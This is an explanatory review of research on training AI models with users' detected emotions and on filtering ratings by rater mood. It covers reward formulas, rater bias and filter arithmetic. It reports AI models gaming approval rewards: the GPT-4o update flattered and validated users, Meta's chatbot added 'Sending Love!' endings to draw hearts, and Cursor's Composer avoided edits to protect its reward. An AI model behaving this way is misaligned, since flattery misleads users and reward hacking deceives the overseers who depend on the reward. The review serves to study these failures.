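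A company can also combine the signs. *TRACE* (2026) describes a monitoring system for AI agents that treats negative language as one sign of dissatisfaction among several. The others include thumbs-down clicks, failed operations, abrupt exits, rephrased or repeated requests, and sudden changes of topic. The system multiplies its confidence in each sign by a weight and keeps the largest result:

$$c = \max_s \, (w_s \cdot \text{conf}_s)$$

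Clicks, failures and exits have a weight of 1, and any of them triggers a search for the cause. Signs in the user's language have a weight of 0.8 or 0.5 and trigger the search only if $c$ reaches 0.7. A sign with a weight of 0.8 therefore needs a confidence of at least 87.5 percent, and one with a weight of 0.5 can never be enough. Because the formula takes the largest value rather than the sum, three weak signs count no more than one. Giving abrupt exits full weight is also questionable because, as Hernandez Caralt and colleagues point out, people hang up for reasons unrelated to frustration.

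## Using detected emotion as a reward

A company that can detect signs of dissatisfaction can also use them to calculate a reward and train its assistant to increase it. Researchers tried this with robots and facial expressions long before chatbots were common. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early experiment by Joost Broekens, whose robot learned faster when he added a person's facial expressions to its ordinary reward. Later experiments tested how much a machine could learn from people's reactions alone.

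### Watching a game for money

In the EMPATHIC study, Cui and colleagues had 17 people watch a simulated bus drive around a grid. The bus gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the bus's score, which gave them a reason to care. The team told them only that it was recording their reactions for research. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from the observers' faces and head movements which of the three events had just happened.

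The network predicted the reward directly from observers' faces without naming an emotion, so it didn't depend on any claim about what they felt. But a company can train such a network only on a task where it already knows the correct reward.

The test was to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst using only people's reactions. The score, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, with 0 expected from guessing. The network did significantly better than guessing on new recordings of the same people. Six of the researchers tried the task by eye and averaged 0.21, which means they put about 60 percent of the pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, and one did worse than guessing.

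The team also let the bus learn live from ten new observers. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a bus driving at random, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best possible driving. They also adapted the network to a task in which 14 of the original observers watched a robot sort rubbish for recycling. The network's ranking of eight runs had a tau of 0.70 with the true ranking.

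That last result is the most encouraging, because the network had learned from a different task. But the ranking pooled about a dozen people's reactions to each run, and a coding assistant usually gets one person's reaction to each answer. Cui and colleagues also point out that their observers only had to watch, while real users are busy with their own work.

### Teaching a drone by smiling

Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel (2022), in *Teaching Drones on the Fly*, asked 16 volunteers to teach a simulated drone which of three objects to look for on each of three commands. The volunteer gave a command, watched a video of the drone flying to an object, and then had five seconds to react in front of a webcam. A standard classifier estimated the probability of seven facial expressions, and the team combined these into a reward:

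$$r = 3P_{\text{happy}} + P_{\text{surprise}} - 2P_{\text{disgust}} - 2P_{\text{fear}} - 3P_{\text{anger}} - 3P_{\text{sad}}$$

A neutral rating adds nothing to the reward. If the classifier rates a face 60 percent happy, 30 percent neutral and 10 percent angry, the reward is (3 × 0.6) − (3 × 0.1), or 1.5. The drone averaged the rewards for each choice and next time made the choice with the highest average.

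The drone learned all three commands in 12 of 21 sessions (57 percent), compared with about 4 percent expected from guessing. The volunteers also marked each of their 157 reactions as positive or negative. A simple model that predicted these marks from the classifier's output was wrong 20 percent of the time, though it was apparently tested on the same reactions used to fit it. Many reactions meant as negative received a positive reward, and a few volunteers' approving and disapproving faces were hard to tell apart.

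These volunteers were trying to show the drone whether they were satisfied, so their expressions were explicit feedback, like a thumbs-up. A programmer who isn't trying to teach the assistant would probably be harder to learn from, since spontaneous expressions are less reliable than posed ones.

### Spreading one rating over a conversation

Someone who has talked for half an hour can say whether they enjoyed it, but would struggle to say which remarks deserve the credit. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Global Reward to Local Rewards*, used the listener's face to divide up the credit. They worked with 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which averaged 159 turns and ended with each person rating how positive or negative they had felt. Their method, called GELI, trains a reward model to score each turn from its text by minimising

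$$L = \lambda\Big(R - \sum_t r_t\Big)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\operatorname{mean}_t\,(f_t - r_t)^2$$

Here $R$ is the final rating, $r_t$ is the score for turn $t$, and $f_t$ is 1 if a classifier labeled the listener as looking happy and 0 otherwise. The first term keeps the sum of the turn scores close to the final rating, and the second gives higher scores to turns that made the listener look happy. The balance between them is set by $\lambda$.

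The team used this reward to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and recruited 300 crowd workers to judge its replies to conversation excerpts. The table shows the percentage of replies that workers picked for each quality. The last column is for a second set of conversations, written by a language model.

| Training reward | Likely to make the listener feel positive | Would use this chatbot again | Positive feeling, second collection |
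|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 27 | 28 | 70 |
| Final rating only | 16 | 11 | 31 |
| Face only | 25 | 26 | 57 |
| Both | 44 | 42 | 74 |

Training on faces alone made the model worse than the original on five of eight qualities in the first collection and on all eight in the second. Training on both faces and explicit ratings improved nearly all of them. The experiment therefore supports using faces to interpret an explicit rating, but not to replace one.

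Even the improvement calls for caution, because the team trained each version only once and the workers read short excerpts instead of talking to the chatbot. The workers also gave the real people's recorded replies only 16 percent for positive feeling, well below the original Llama 2's score. Spoken replies often look like "Uh huh. Yeah." on paper, so the workers may have favoured fuller and warmer writing over good conversation.

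The happy faces themselves were weak evidence of a good remark. Lee and colleagues asked people who could not see the listener to read turns and judge whether each would make the listener feel good. The readers said yes for 61 percent of the turns that had drawn a happy face and 52 percent of the others.

### A reward from the user's next message

Most chatbot users type, so their next message is easier to collect than their facial expression. Zhang (2026), in *ARF-RLHF*, turns that message into a reward. A small text model reads it and estimates the probabilities that it is negative, neutral or positive. The score for the assistant's previous answer is

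$$S = P_{\text{positive}} - P_{\text{negative}}$$

In Zhang's example, a message rated 2 percent positive, 90 percent neutral and 8 percent negative gets a score of −0.06, so it hardly affects training. This is sensible for the many flat replies an assistant gets, but it also gives the most expressive users the most influence on the assistant.

A second small model then learns to predict the user's reaction from the prompt and the answer. It serves as the reward model because it can score answers no user has seen. Half of its training examples come from older emotion data, to keep it from forgetting that data as it adapts to recent users.

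Finally, the language model writes new answers, and Zhang's training algorithm, TraceBias, adds up their scores over the conversation, with later turns counting slightly less. It compares this total with the total for earlier, stored answers, and is meant to make the model more likely to write answers that beat them. (The published formula subtracts the totals in the opposite order, which would favour worse-scoring answers. This is presumably a misprint.)

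The text model that starts the process was right on 70 to 76 percent of messages in five test sets. The messages came from everyday dialogues, tweets, Reddit comments and people's accounts of emotional events, not from replies to an AI's answers. Zhang converted the sets' emotion labels into levels of satisfaction, with grief and confusion as negative and surprise as positive. A user who mentions a death in the family could therefore lower the score of a good answer. The accuracy figure doesn't measure how often this would happen, and detecting dissatisfaction in real chats has proved difficult.

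#### Who judged the improvement?

Zhang compared TraceBias with two common training methods on four small language models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a model to earn higher scores from a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, without a reward model. TraceBias beat PPO by an average of 3.3 percent and DPO by 7.6 percent.

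This evaluation wasn't independent, because the same reward model picked the better answer in each training pair and graded the finished models. Zhang chose this design because language-model judges' verdicts change when their instructions are reworded, whereas a single fixed scorer applies the same standard to every method. The design is a reasonable way to find out which algorithm raises a given score most, but it can't show that the answers got better, because the scorer would overrate the same kinds of answer in the test as in training. It may also favour TraceBias, which learns from the size of each score, while DPO learns only which of two answers scored higher.

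This comparison also used no reactions from real users. Zhang simulated their feedback by adding stock phrases, such as "Great! You gave a correct answer" and "Your answer is absolutely wrong!" Real messages are rarely so clear, and these phrases also make it explicit that the feeling is about the answer.

Zhang ran two further tests with outside judges. In one, the language model DeepSeek-V3 preferred TraceBias's answers to the original model's 52 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for DPO and 43 percent for PPO. But DeepSeek-V3 had also supplied the preferences used in training. The other test used preferences from people, with GPT-5 as the judge, and DPO won 57 percent of the time to TraceBias's 54 percent. So TraceBias lost its lead over DPO in the test whose judge was least connected to the training. That test used people's deliberate choices between answers, so even a win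 would have been weak evidence about emotional reactions. Zhang lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

### Why a usable signal may not mean good answers

The bus and drone studies show that a machine can learn something from people's reactions when those people are paying attention and can see the result. The observers saw the bus crash, and the volunteers knew which object they wanted. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction often can't tell whether the answer is right, and may be as pleased with a wrong answer stated confidently as with a correct one.

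None of these experiments tested whether people react better to better answers in everyday use. Testing that would require collecting reactions from ordinary users and having experts check the same answers without seeing the reactions. Until someone does this, a rise in pleased reactions could mean better answers, a more charming assistant or both.

### What happened when companies trained on approval

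Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried a reward similar to detected emotion on Meta's chatbot. Users could add a heart to an answer, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answers would get one. A heart records that someone was pleased, as a detected emotion can, but the user gives it deliberately. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages, often to end a conversation warmly.

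The team combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. In a live trial, a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased their rate by 9.7 percent, and a weight of 0.3 increased it by 28 percent. The assistant's tone became more positive and "bubbly". When the team pushed too hard for hearts, the model began to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract them.

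Han and colleagues state in their introduction that the model kept its helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in their detailed results. Helpfulness fell more as the weight on hearts rose. The hearts model also tended to score justified refusals lower, since people seldom reward an assistant for refusing. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

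OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of user approval failing as a reward. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An assistant trained on pleasant reactions might therefore not learn mainly to calm people down, since an angry person may be more pleased by agreement than by soothing.

The case is only indirect evidence about emotion inference, because OpenAI trained on clicks rather than detected emotion. The company also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, and the results of its other tests generally looked good.

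### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They start from the ideal result of RLHF, in which the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

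Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the probability of agreeing is then

$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The covariance, taken over the original model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to earn the high rewards. When training pushes only gently, the formula reduces approximately to

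$$\Delta \approx \beta\, p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where $p$ is the original chance of agreeing and the last bracket is the difference between the average rewards.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. With $\beta = 2$, training raises the rate of agreement to about 40 percent, and with $\beta = 4$ to about 65 percent. If the original model had agreed only 1 percent of the time, $\beta = 2$ would raise the rate to less than 3 percent. The same reward therefore adds fewer percentage points of agreement when the model rarely agreed before training. Under strong training, though, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

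The difference in rewards comes from the people who judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues show that it depends on the log-odds of judges preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged across pairs of answers. A strong preference for correction in a few pairs can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement in many. Suppose judges prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in three pairs, but only 5 percent of the time in a fourth. The average log-odds is about −0.43, so the reward would favour correction.

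They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, because that person may share the mistaken belief. They didn't test this. If they are right, it's a serious problem for emotional rewards, which nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt. A separate rater has less reason to be pleased when the assistant confirms that person's mistake.

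To see how common the problem is, the team took factual questions and added a user's wrong opinion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest. Optimising for a human-trained reward therefore strengthens the reward's existing bias, which doesn't always favour flattery.

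### What proponents would do about it

Most proponents don't suggest training on emotion alone. Lee and colleagues' results support combining emotion with explicit ratings, and Han and colleagues found that giving hearts a small weight increased their number with little loss of helpfulness. Choosing the weights is difficult, though. OpenAI also combined several rewards, and adding another still upset the balance.

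Another answer is to penalise agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from making sycophancy worse:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A$$

The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. In the example above, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would exactly cancel the advantage of agreeing. The team didn't train a model this way, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To use it, a company needs software that can recognise both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. Endorsement can be subtle, and a model under training may learn forms of flattery that the software doesn't detect.

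A company could also look beyond the immediate reaction. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for this reason. When the share of a new user's messages that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. But people may also come back to an assistant because it flatters them, so retention isn't an independent check on quality.

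Cursor's developers rely more on what users do with the assistant's work. Besides the fall in dissatisfied messages, Jackson and colleagues report that the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent. They also report that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Users might well have found these questions polite and careful, but the team noticed the problem because it was tracking how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward.

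Jackson and colleagues argue that every such trick works like a bug report, and that raising the reward improves the model if the reward "truly captures what users want". That condition is easier to check in programming, where broken code won't run, than in most conversations. Someone who receives flattering but bad advice about a job or a relationship may not find out for months.

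## Filtering and weighting ratings by the rater's emotion

A company that won't use emotion as a reward may still want to use it to decide which ratings to drop or give less weight. This makes sense only if angry raters are less accurate than calm ones.

### Does mood make ratings worse?

If the mood-as-information view is right, a rater's mood should affect their ratings. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes this view, which holds that people often judge a thing by how they feel about it and can mistake an existing mood for a reaction to the thing. Even finding a coin in a copying machine, or learning that a favourite soccer team had won, changed how people rated their lives as a whole. The effect should be larger when the mood is strong and the other evidence is weak, so mood probably affects a rater choosing between two nearly equal answers more than one comparing working code with broken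 code.

Psychologists call an emotion integral if the thing being judged provokes it, and incidental if it comes from elsewhere, as anger about a deadline does. A filter should remove only the influence of incidental anger, but the label "angry" covers both kinds.

Some evidence from a working product suggests that users' earlier feelings affect their later ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in production, describes models that predict users' thumbs-up clicks. These models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the quality of the latest answer. The developers did not train directly on the predictions and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers.

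In the most relevant experiment on paid workers, *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020) asked 600 crowd workers to pick a cartoon that matched their mood and then gave them one of four small tasks on one of three interfaces. When workers looked up a shop's rating through a chat interface, those in a pleasant mood were right 68 or 63 percent of the time, depending on the chatbot's style, and those in an unpleasant mood 46 or 43 percent. Accuracy did not differ significantly by mood in the other ten combinations of task and interface. On an ordinary web page, workers in an unpleasant mood got 76 percent of the same look-up questions right, more than workers in a pleasant mood did through the chat. Perhaps people in a bad mood dislike talking to a chatbot but otherwise work well.

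Each combination had only about 11 workers in an unpleasant mood. Nobody assigned the moods at random, so something else about these workers could explain the gap. The tasks also had right answers that a worker could look up or see, unlike most comparisons of chatbot answers.

Selecting people by mood may not have the same effect as changing their mood. Morris, Dontcheva and colleagues (2013), in *Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms*, found that workers did better on creative tasks after the researchers put them in a happy mood, but screening for workers who were already happy gave a different result. An emotion filter screens raters, so experiments that induce a mood only weakly support using one. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, reports fewer labelling errors when software chose annotators by mood and fatigue as well as past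 accuracy. But Mortágua simulated the annotators and programmed them to work worse in a bad mood, so the result is not evidence that real annotators do.

#### Fatigue and the time of day

The evidence on fatigue is better, because companies record when people work. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed several hundred thousand scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, that trained judges gave web pages for Microsoft's search engine Bing. Judges scored pages almost 4 points below average in the hours after midnight and almost 3 points above it at the time of day when scores were highest. They also gave about 1 point more for each hour they had been working, and spent less time on each page. Thomas and colleagues think a tired judge finds it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it.

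On this evidence, raters become too lenient as they tire within a session, whereas a company that filters out anger is worried about harsh ratings. The effects are also small compared with the differences between people. A judge at the upper quartile gave scores 13 to 15 points higher than one at the lower quartile, even after allowing for time. Correcting for differences between raters would therefore help more than correcting for time. Thomas and colleagues suggest mood as one explanation for the daily pattern, but they didn't measure it.

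Long projects can also tire annotators. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of the students began to give longer runs of the same label, as people do when they stop paying attention. Agreement was not lower when the students worked faster, but it was lower when they worked at different times. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. But students who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together, and the later batches combined long gaps with end-of-term deadlines. With only three annotators, it's hard to separate these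 causes.

None of this research compared how accurately angry and calm people judge AI answers. Mood and tiredness can change ratings, sometimes by enough to matter, but the claim that angry raters are less accurate is still mostly a guess.

### A change that raters share

If moods were random, a company could ignore them, because one rater's bad day would cancel another's good one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens when they aren't. They note that many raters work for the same few vendors, on the same schedules, and may see the same distressing material. Suppose that in their usual state raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p_0$, that a fraction $f$ of the judgements come from raters under strain, and that strain changes the probability by $\delta$. The average preference is then

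$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If $p_0$ is 50 percent, a fifth of the judgements are made under strain and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, the average is 53 percent. Collecting ten times as many ratings wouldn't change that. Checks for disagreement wouldn't help much, because raters whose judgements have all shifted in the same direction still agree.

Similar working conditions also make raters less informative as a group. If $N$ raters work in clusters of $n$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements within a cluster, they are worth only

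$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. For 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. The correlation doesn't alter the 3-point change, but it makes such a change much harder to detect.

In the Bradley-Terry model, moving from 50 to 53 percent adds 0.12 to the difference between the two rewards. Training then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If $\beta$ is 4, the odds rise by about 60 percent.

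The arithmetic is sound, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured $\delta$ for people who rate AI answers. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They present the idea as a hypothesis, that strained raters favour answers which acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. It leads to five predictions:

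- Raters prefer such answers more strongly the longer they have been exposed to distressing content.
- Models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models answer distressed users with much more validation than redirection towards help or solutions.
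- When a prompt is borderline, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support where others give a stock refusal.

Their audit is a published plan with no results yet. It would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. An auditor would collect at least five answers per prompt from each model, and software would measure features such as the density of validating phrases, the amount of hedging and how early the first validation comes. The proposed pilot would test three versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, from before preference training, after it, and after a further stage of training on checkable tasks.

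The audit examines what models write, so it can't show why they write it, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. In their pilot, the newest preference labels came from another AI model, GPT-4o. The second prediction is also a weak test, because even calm raters would presumably want a chatbot to be gentler with a grieving person than with someone asking for the boiling point of water. Only the first prediction tests the idea directly, and checking it requires records that AI companies and their vendors keep private.

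The closest thing to a real case comes from Bing, where a daily quality score that normally moved by about 0.1 points dropped by almost 1.5 practically overnight in April 2021. Thomas and colleagues traced the drop to judges in a few countries, most of which had large populations observing a religious festival that had just begun. The score returned to normal when the company collected new labels. The researchers can't prove that tired or hungry judges caused the drop, but averaging tens of thousands of labels a day did not remove it.

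An emotion filter would be poorly suited to correcting a change shared across raters, because a detector calibrated to each rater would classify months of strain as normal.

### How a filter changes the share of complaints

Even if moods do distort ratings, removing ratings by mood introduces a distortion of its own. Let $p$ be the true share of thumbs-down clicks, and suppose that the filter keeps a thumbs-down with probability $k_D$ and a thumbs-up with probability $k_U$. Of $N$ ratings, the company keeps $Npk_D$ thumbs-down and $N(1-p)k_U$ thumbs-up. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of a thumbs-down in the kept data, and taking logarithms gives

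$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{k_D}{k_U}$$

where $p'$ is the share the company sees. The last term is zero only when the filter keeps both kinds of click equally often. If it keeps 66 percent of thumbs-down and 87 percent of thumbs-up, the term is −0.28, and a true share of 50 percent appears as 43 percent.

Those two rates follow from fairly ordinary assumptions. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are bad. Users get angry after 40 percent of the bad answers and 5 percent of the good ones. The detector has a recall of 70 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. For now, assume that every bad answer gets a thumbs-down and every good one a thumbs-up.

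| | Bad answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| User is angry | 800 | 400 |
| Angry and flagged | 560 | 280 |
| Calm but flagged | 120 | 760 |
| Dropped | 680 (34%) | 1,040 (13%) |
| Kept | 1,320 | 6,960 |

The share of bad answers falls from 20 percent to 15.9 percent (1,320 of 8,280). A manager who compared the months before and after the filter would conclude that the assistant had improved by a fifth, though it had not changed.

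A more accurate detector makes this bias worse. A perfect one would drop all 800 angry ratings of bad answers and all 400 of good ones, and the share of bad answers would appear to be 13.6 percent. The bias arises because anger is linked to bad answers, and a more accurate detector makes the removal of ratings depend more closely on anger.

#### What the reward model learns

The filter does less harm to a reward model than to the manager's chart, at least in the simplest case. If each of the filter's two rates is the same for every kind of answer, the filter shifts every answer's log-odds by −0.28, so the differences between rewards and the ranking of answers don't change.

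Some faults make people much angrier than others. Suppose that half the users who receive a long-winded answer click thumbs-down, and so do half of those whose files the assistant has damaged. Among those who click thumbs-down, 10 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second are angry. With the same detector, the company keeps 84 percent of the first group's thumbs-down and 42 percent of the second's. If it keeps 87 percent of thumbs-up in both cases, thumbs-down will make up 49 percent of the remaining ratings for long-winded answers and 33 percent for damaged files, so the reward model would learn to score damaging files higher than giving a long-winded answer.

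#### Two groups of users

Detectors make more mistakes about some groups than others, as studies of faces and dialects have found. Suppose a second group of users also receives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are bad, and gets angry just as often, but the detector's false-positive rate for them is 20 percent. For this group, the filter drops 800 ratings of bad answers and 1,800 of good ones.

| | First group | Second group |
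|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Ratings dropped | 1,720 | 2,600 |
| Ratings kept | 8,280 | 7,400 |
| Apparent share of bad answers | 15.9% | 16.2% |

The apparent quality is almost the same for both groups, so a company that compared only these shares would not notice a problem. The extra mistakes mostly affect calm people who liked their answers, which slightly reduces the bias against complaints. But the second group is harmed because it loses 26 percent of its ratings, while the first loses 17 percent. Preferences that only the second group has, such as wanting the assistant to understand its dialect, therefore have about a tenth less influence on training.

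#### Weighting instead of dropping

Giving flagged ratings a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 reduces the bias without removing it. If the detector flags a share $d$ of some type of rating, the effective rate of keeping it is

$$k = 1 - d(1-w)$$

If the ratings get a weight of 0.5 instead of being dropped, the effective rates in the first example are 83 percent for bad answers and 93.5 percent for good ones. The share of bad answers then appears as 18.2 percent, which is 1.8 points below the true share, compared with 4.1 points below when the ratings were dropped.

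#### Could the filter cancel another bias?

Users who click to rate answers are an unusual sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose clicks implied that 34 percent of its answers were good, when the estimated true figure was 83 percent, because dissatisfied users click far more. Dropping angry ratings with the filter from the example would correct only a small part of this error, raising the system's apparent figure from 34 to about 40 percent.

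Morandi and Viswanathan correct the bias by estimating how often users with good and bad experiences leave feedback on each topic. In simulations based on a public set of AI answers, their estimate of quality was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average. The correction needed outside information about response rates, such as how often thumbs-up clicks arrive. Without it, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that answers also differ in how likely they are to draw any reaction, so silence can't be counted as disapproval. Filtering by emotion adds another unknown rate to these.

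### When filtering would help

The first example put filtering at a disadvantage by assuming that every click was correct. Suppose instead that the 400 people who were angry after a good answer were angry about something else and clicked thumbs-down. Filtering then reduces the number of complaints from 2,400 to 1,440, and the share that are wrong from one in six to one in twelve. The apparent share of bad answers falls from 24 percent to 17.4 percent, which is too low but closer to the true 20 percent.

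That improves the quality of the complaints, and it is the strongest argument for this kind of filter. But to remove 280 wrong complaints, the company also discards 680 correct ones and 760 correct thumbs-up from calm users. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how often angry users are wrong.

#### Trolls and careless voters

Some feedback should be discarded. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies how trolls can corrupt a classifier that learns from users to recognise unsafe messages. In its simulations, half the users were trolls of various types. The most successful filter in the study repeatedly trained a classifier on part of the data and compared its predictions with the labels on the rest. It removed every user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed any remaining labels that looked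 wrong. The table gives the final classifier's error rate.

| Users mixed with the honest ones | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% |
| Trolls who reverse most of their labels | 31% | 12% |
| Lazy users who label mostly at random | 16% | 8% |
| "Gaslight" trolls who send only subtle unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 28% |

Filtering can help a great deal against hostile users, does little harm when there are none, and makes things worse against cunning ones. It also discards good examples. With the trolls who reversed labels, only 54 percent of the examples the filter removed were bad.

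This filter uses each user's record of labels, so it doesn't need to infer mood. Mood may not show whether feedback is honest, since a troll may be cheerful and an angry customer may be sincere. Crowd workers who read real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 judged 31 percent of the human messages to be of poor quality. Only 42 percent of those poor messages were rude or inappropriate. The rest were off topic, nonsensical or faulty in some other way, and a hostility detector would have missed them. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to filter the chatbot's feedback by user.

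Careless ratings are harder to find than hostile ones. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) considers public leaderboards, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. If people who didn't care cast 10 percent of the votes, two of the three models examined could move by five places. A careless vote often looks the same as an honest vote between two answers of similar quality, and we have no reason to expect a bored voter to look angry.

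### Checking ratings without inferring emotions

Companies have older ways of finding unreliable ratings, and most of them work whatever the cause. These methods suit paid raters better than users, because a company can choose what its paid raters see.

The simplest way to check a rater's consistency is to show them the same item twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators score how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and later showed them some pairs again in reverse order. No second score differed from the first by more than one point, but different annotators agreed only modestly about overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37. A company that treated disagreement with the majority as a sign of carelessness or bad temper would have penalised people who applied their own standard consistently.

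Other raters are less consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. But dropping inconsistent raters can also change the results. In a collection of judgements about harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the rest reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this produces a better reward model. The formula for the share of complaints applies here too, since any filter that keeps one verdict more often than another will change the totals, whether it selects by mood or by consistency.

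#### Check questions

A company can also mix in questions whose answers it already knows. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the items and tosses a coin on the others. If an attentive rater always gets a check question right, the expected score is

$$\eta + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1+\eta}{2}$$

A rater who gets 90 percent of the questions right is therefore attending to about 80 percent of the items. This estimate is rough when there are few questions. With 20 questions, its standard error is about 13 percentage points, so dismissing someone over two mistakes would be unwise.

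*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using check questions to motivate raters to work carefully, as well as to catch those who don't. But a check question needs a clear answer, so it can't cover items that lack one, where mood is most likely to sway raters.

#### Estimating each rater's reliability

When several people rate each answer, a company can estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing which answers are good. The classic method, named after the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, starts by giving each answer a provisional label of good or bad, for example by majority vote. It uses these labels to estimate how often each rater recognizes good answers and how often they recognize bad ones, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is good. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely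 change.

Suppose the method finds that one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, and that good and bad answers are equally common. The first calls an answer good and the other two call it bad. The odds that it is good are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

or 80 percent, so one reliable rater outweighs two poor ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to the comparisons used in RLHF and weights them accordingly.

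This approach can even use labels from trolls. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, simulated 50 users, five of whom labelled each message as safe or unsafe. When 90 percent of the users were trolls who nearly always gave the wrong label, a method from the same family still recovered the right labels, because a reliably wrong label is as informative as a reliably right one. When the trolls labelled at random, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote. Ilagan also had to assume that most messages were safe, since you can't tell from the pattern of labels alone which side is lying.

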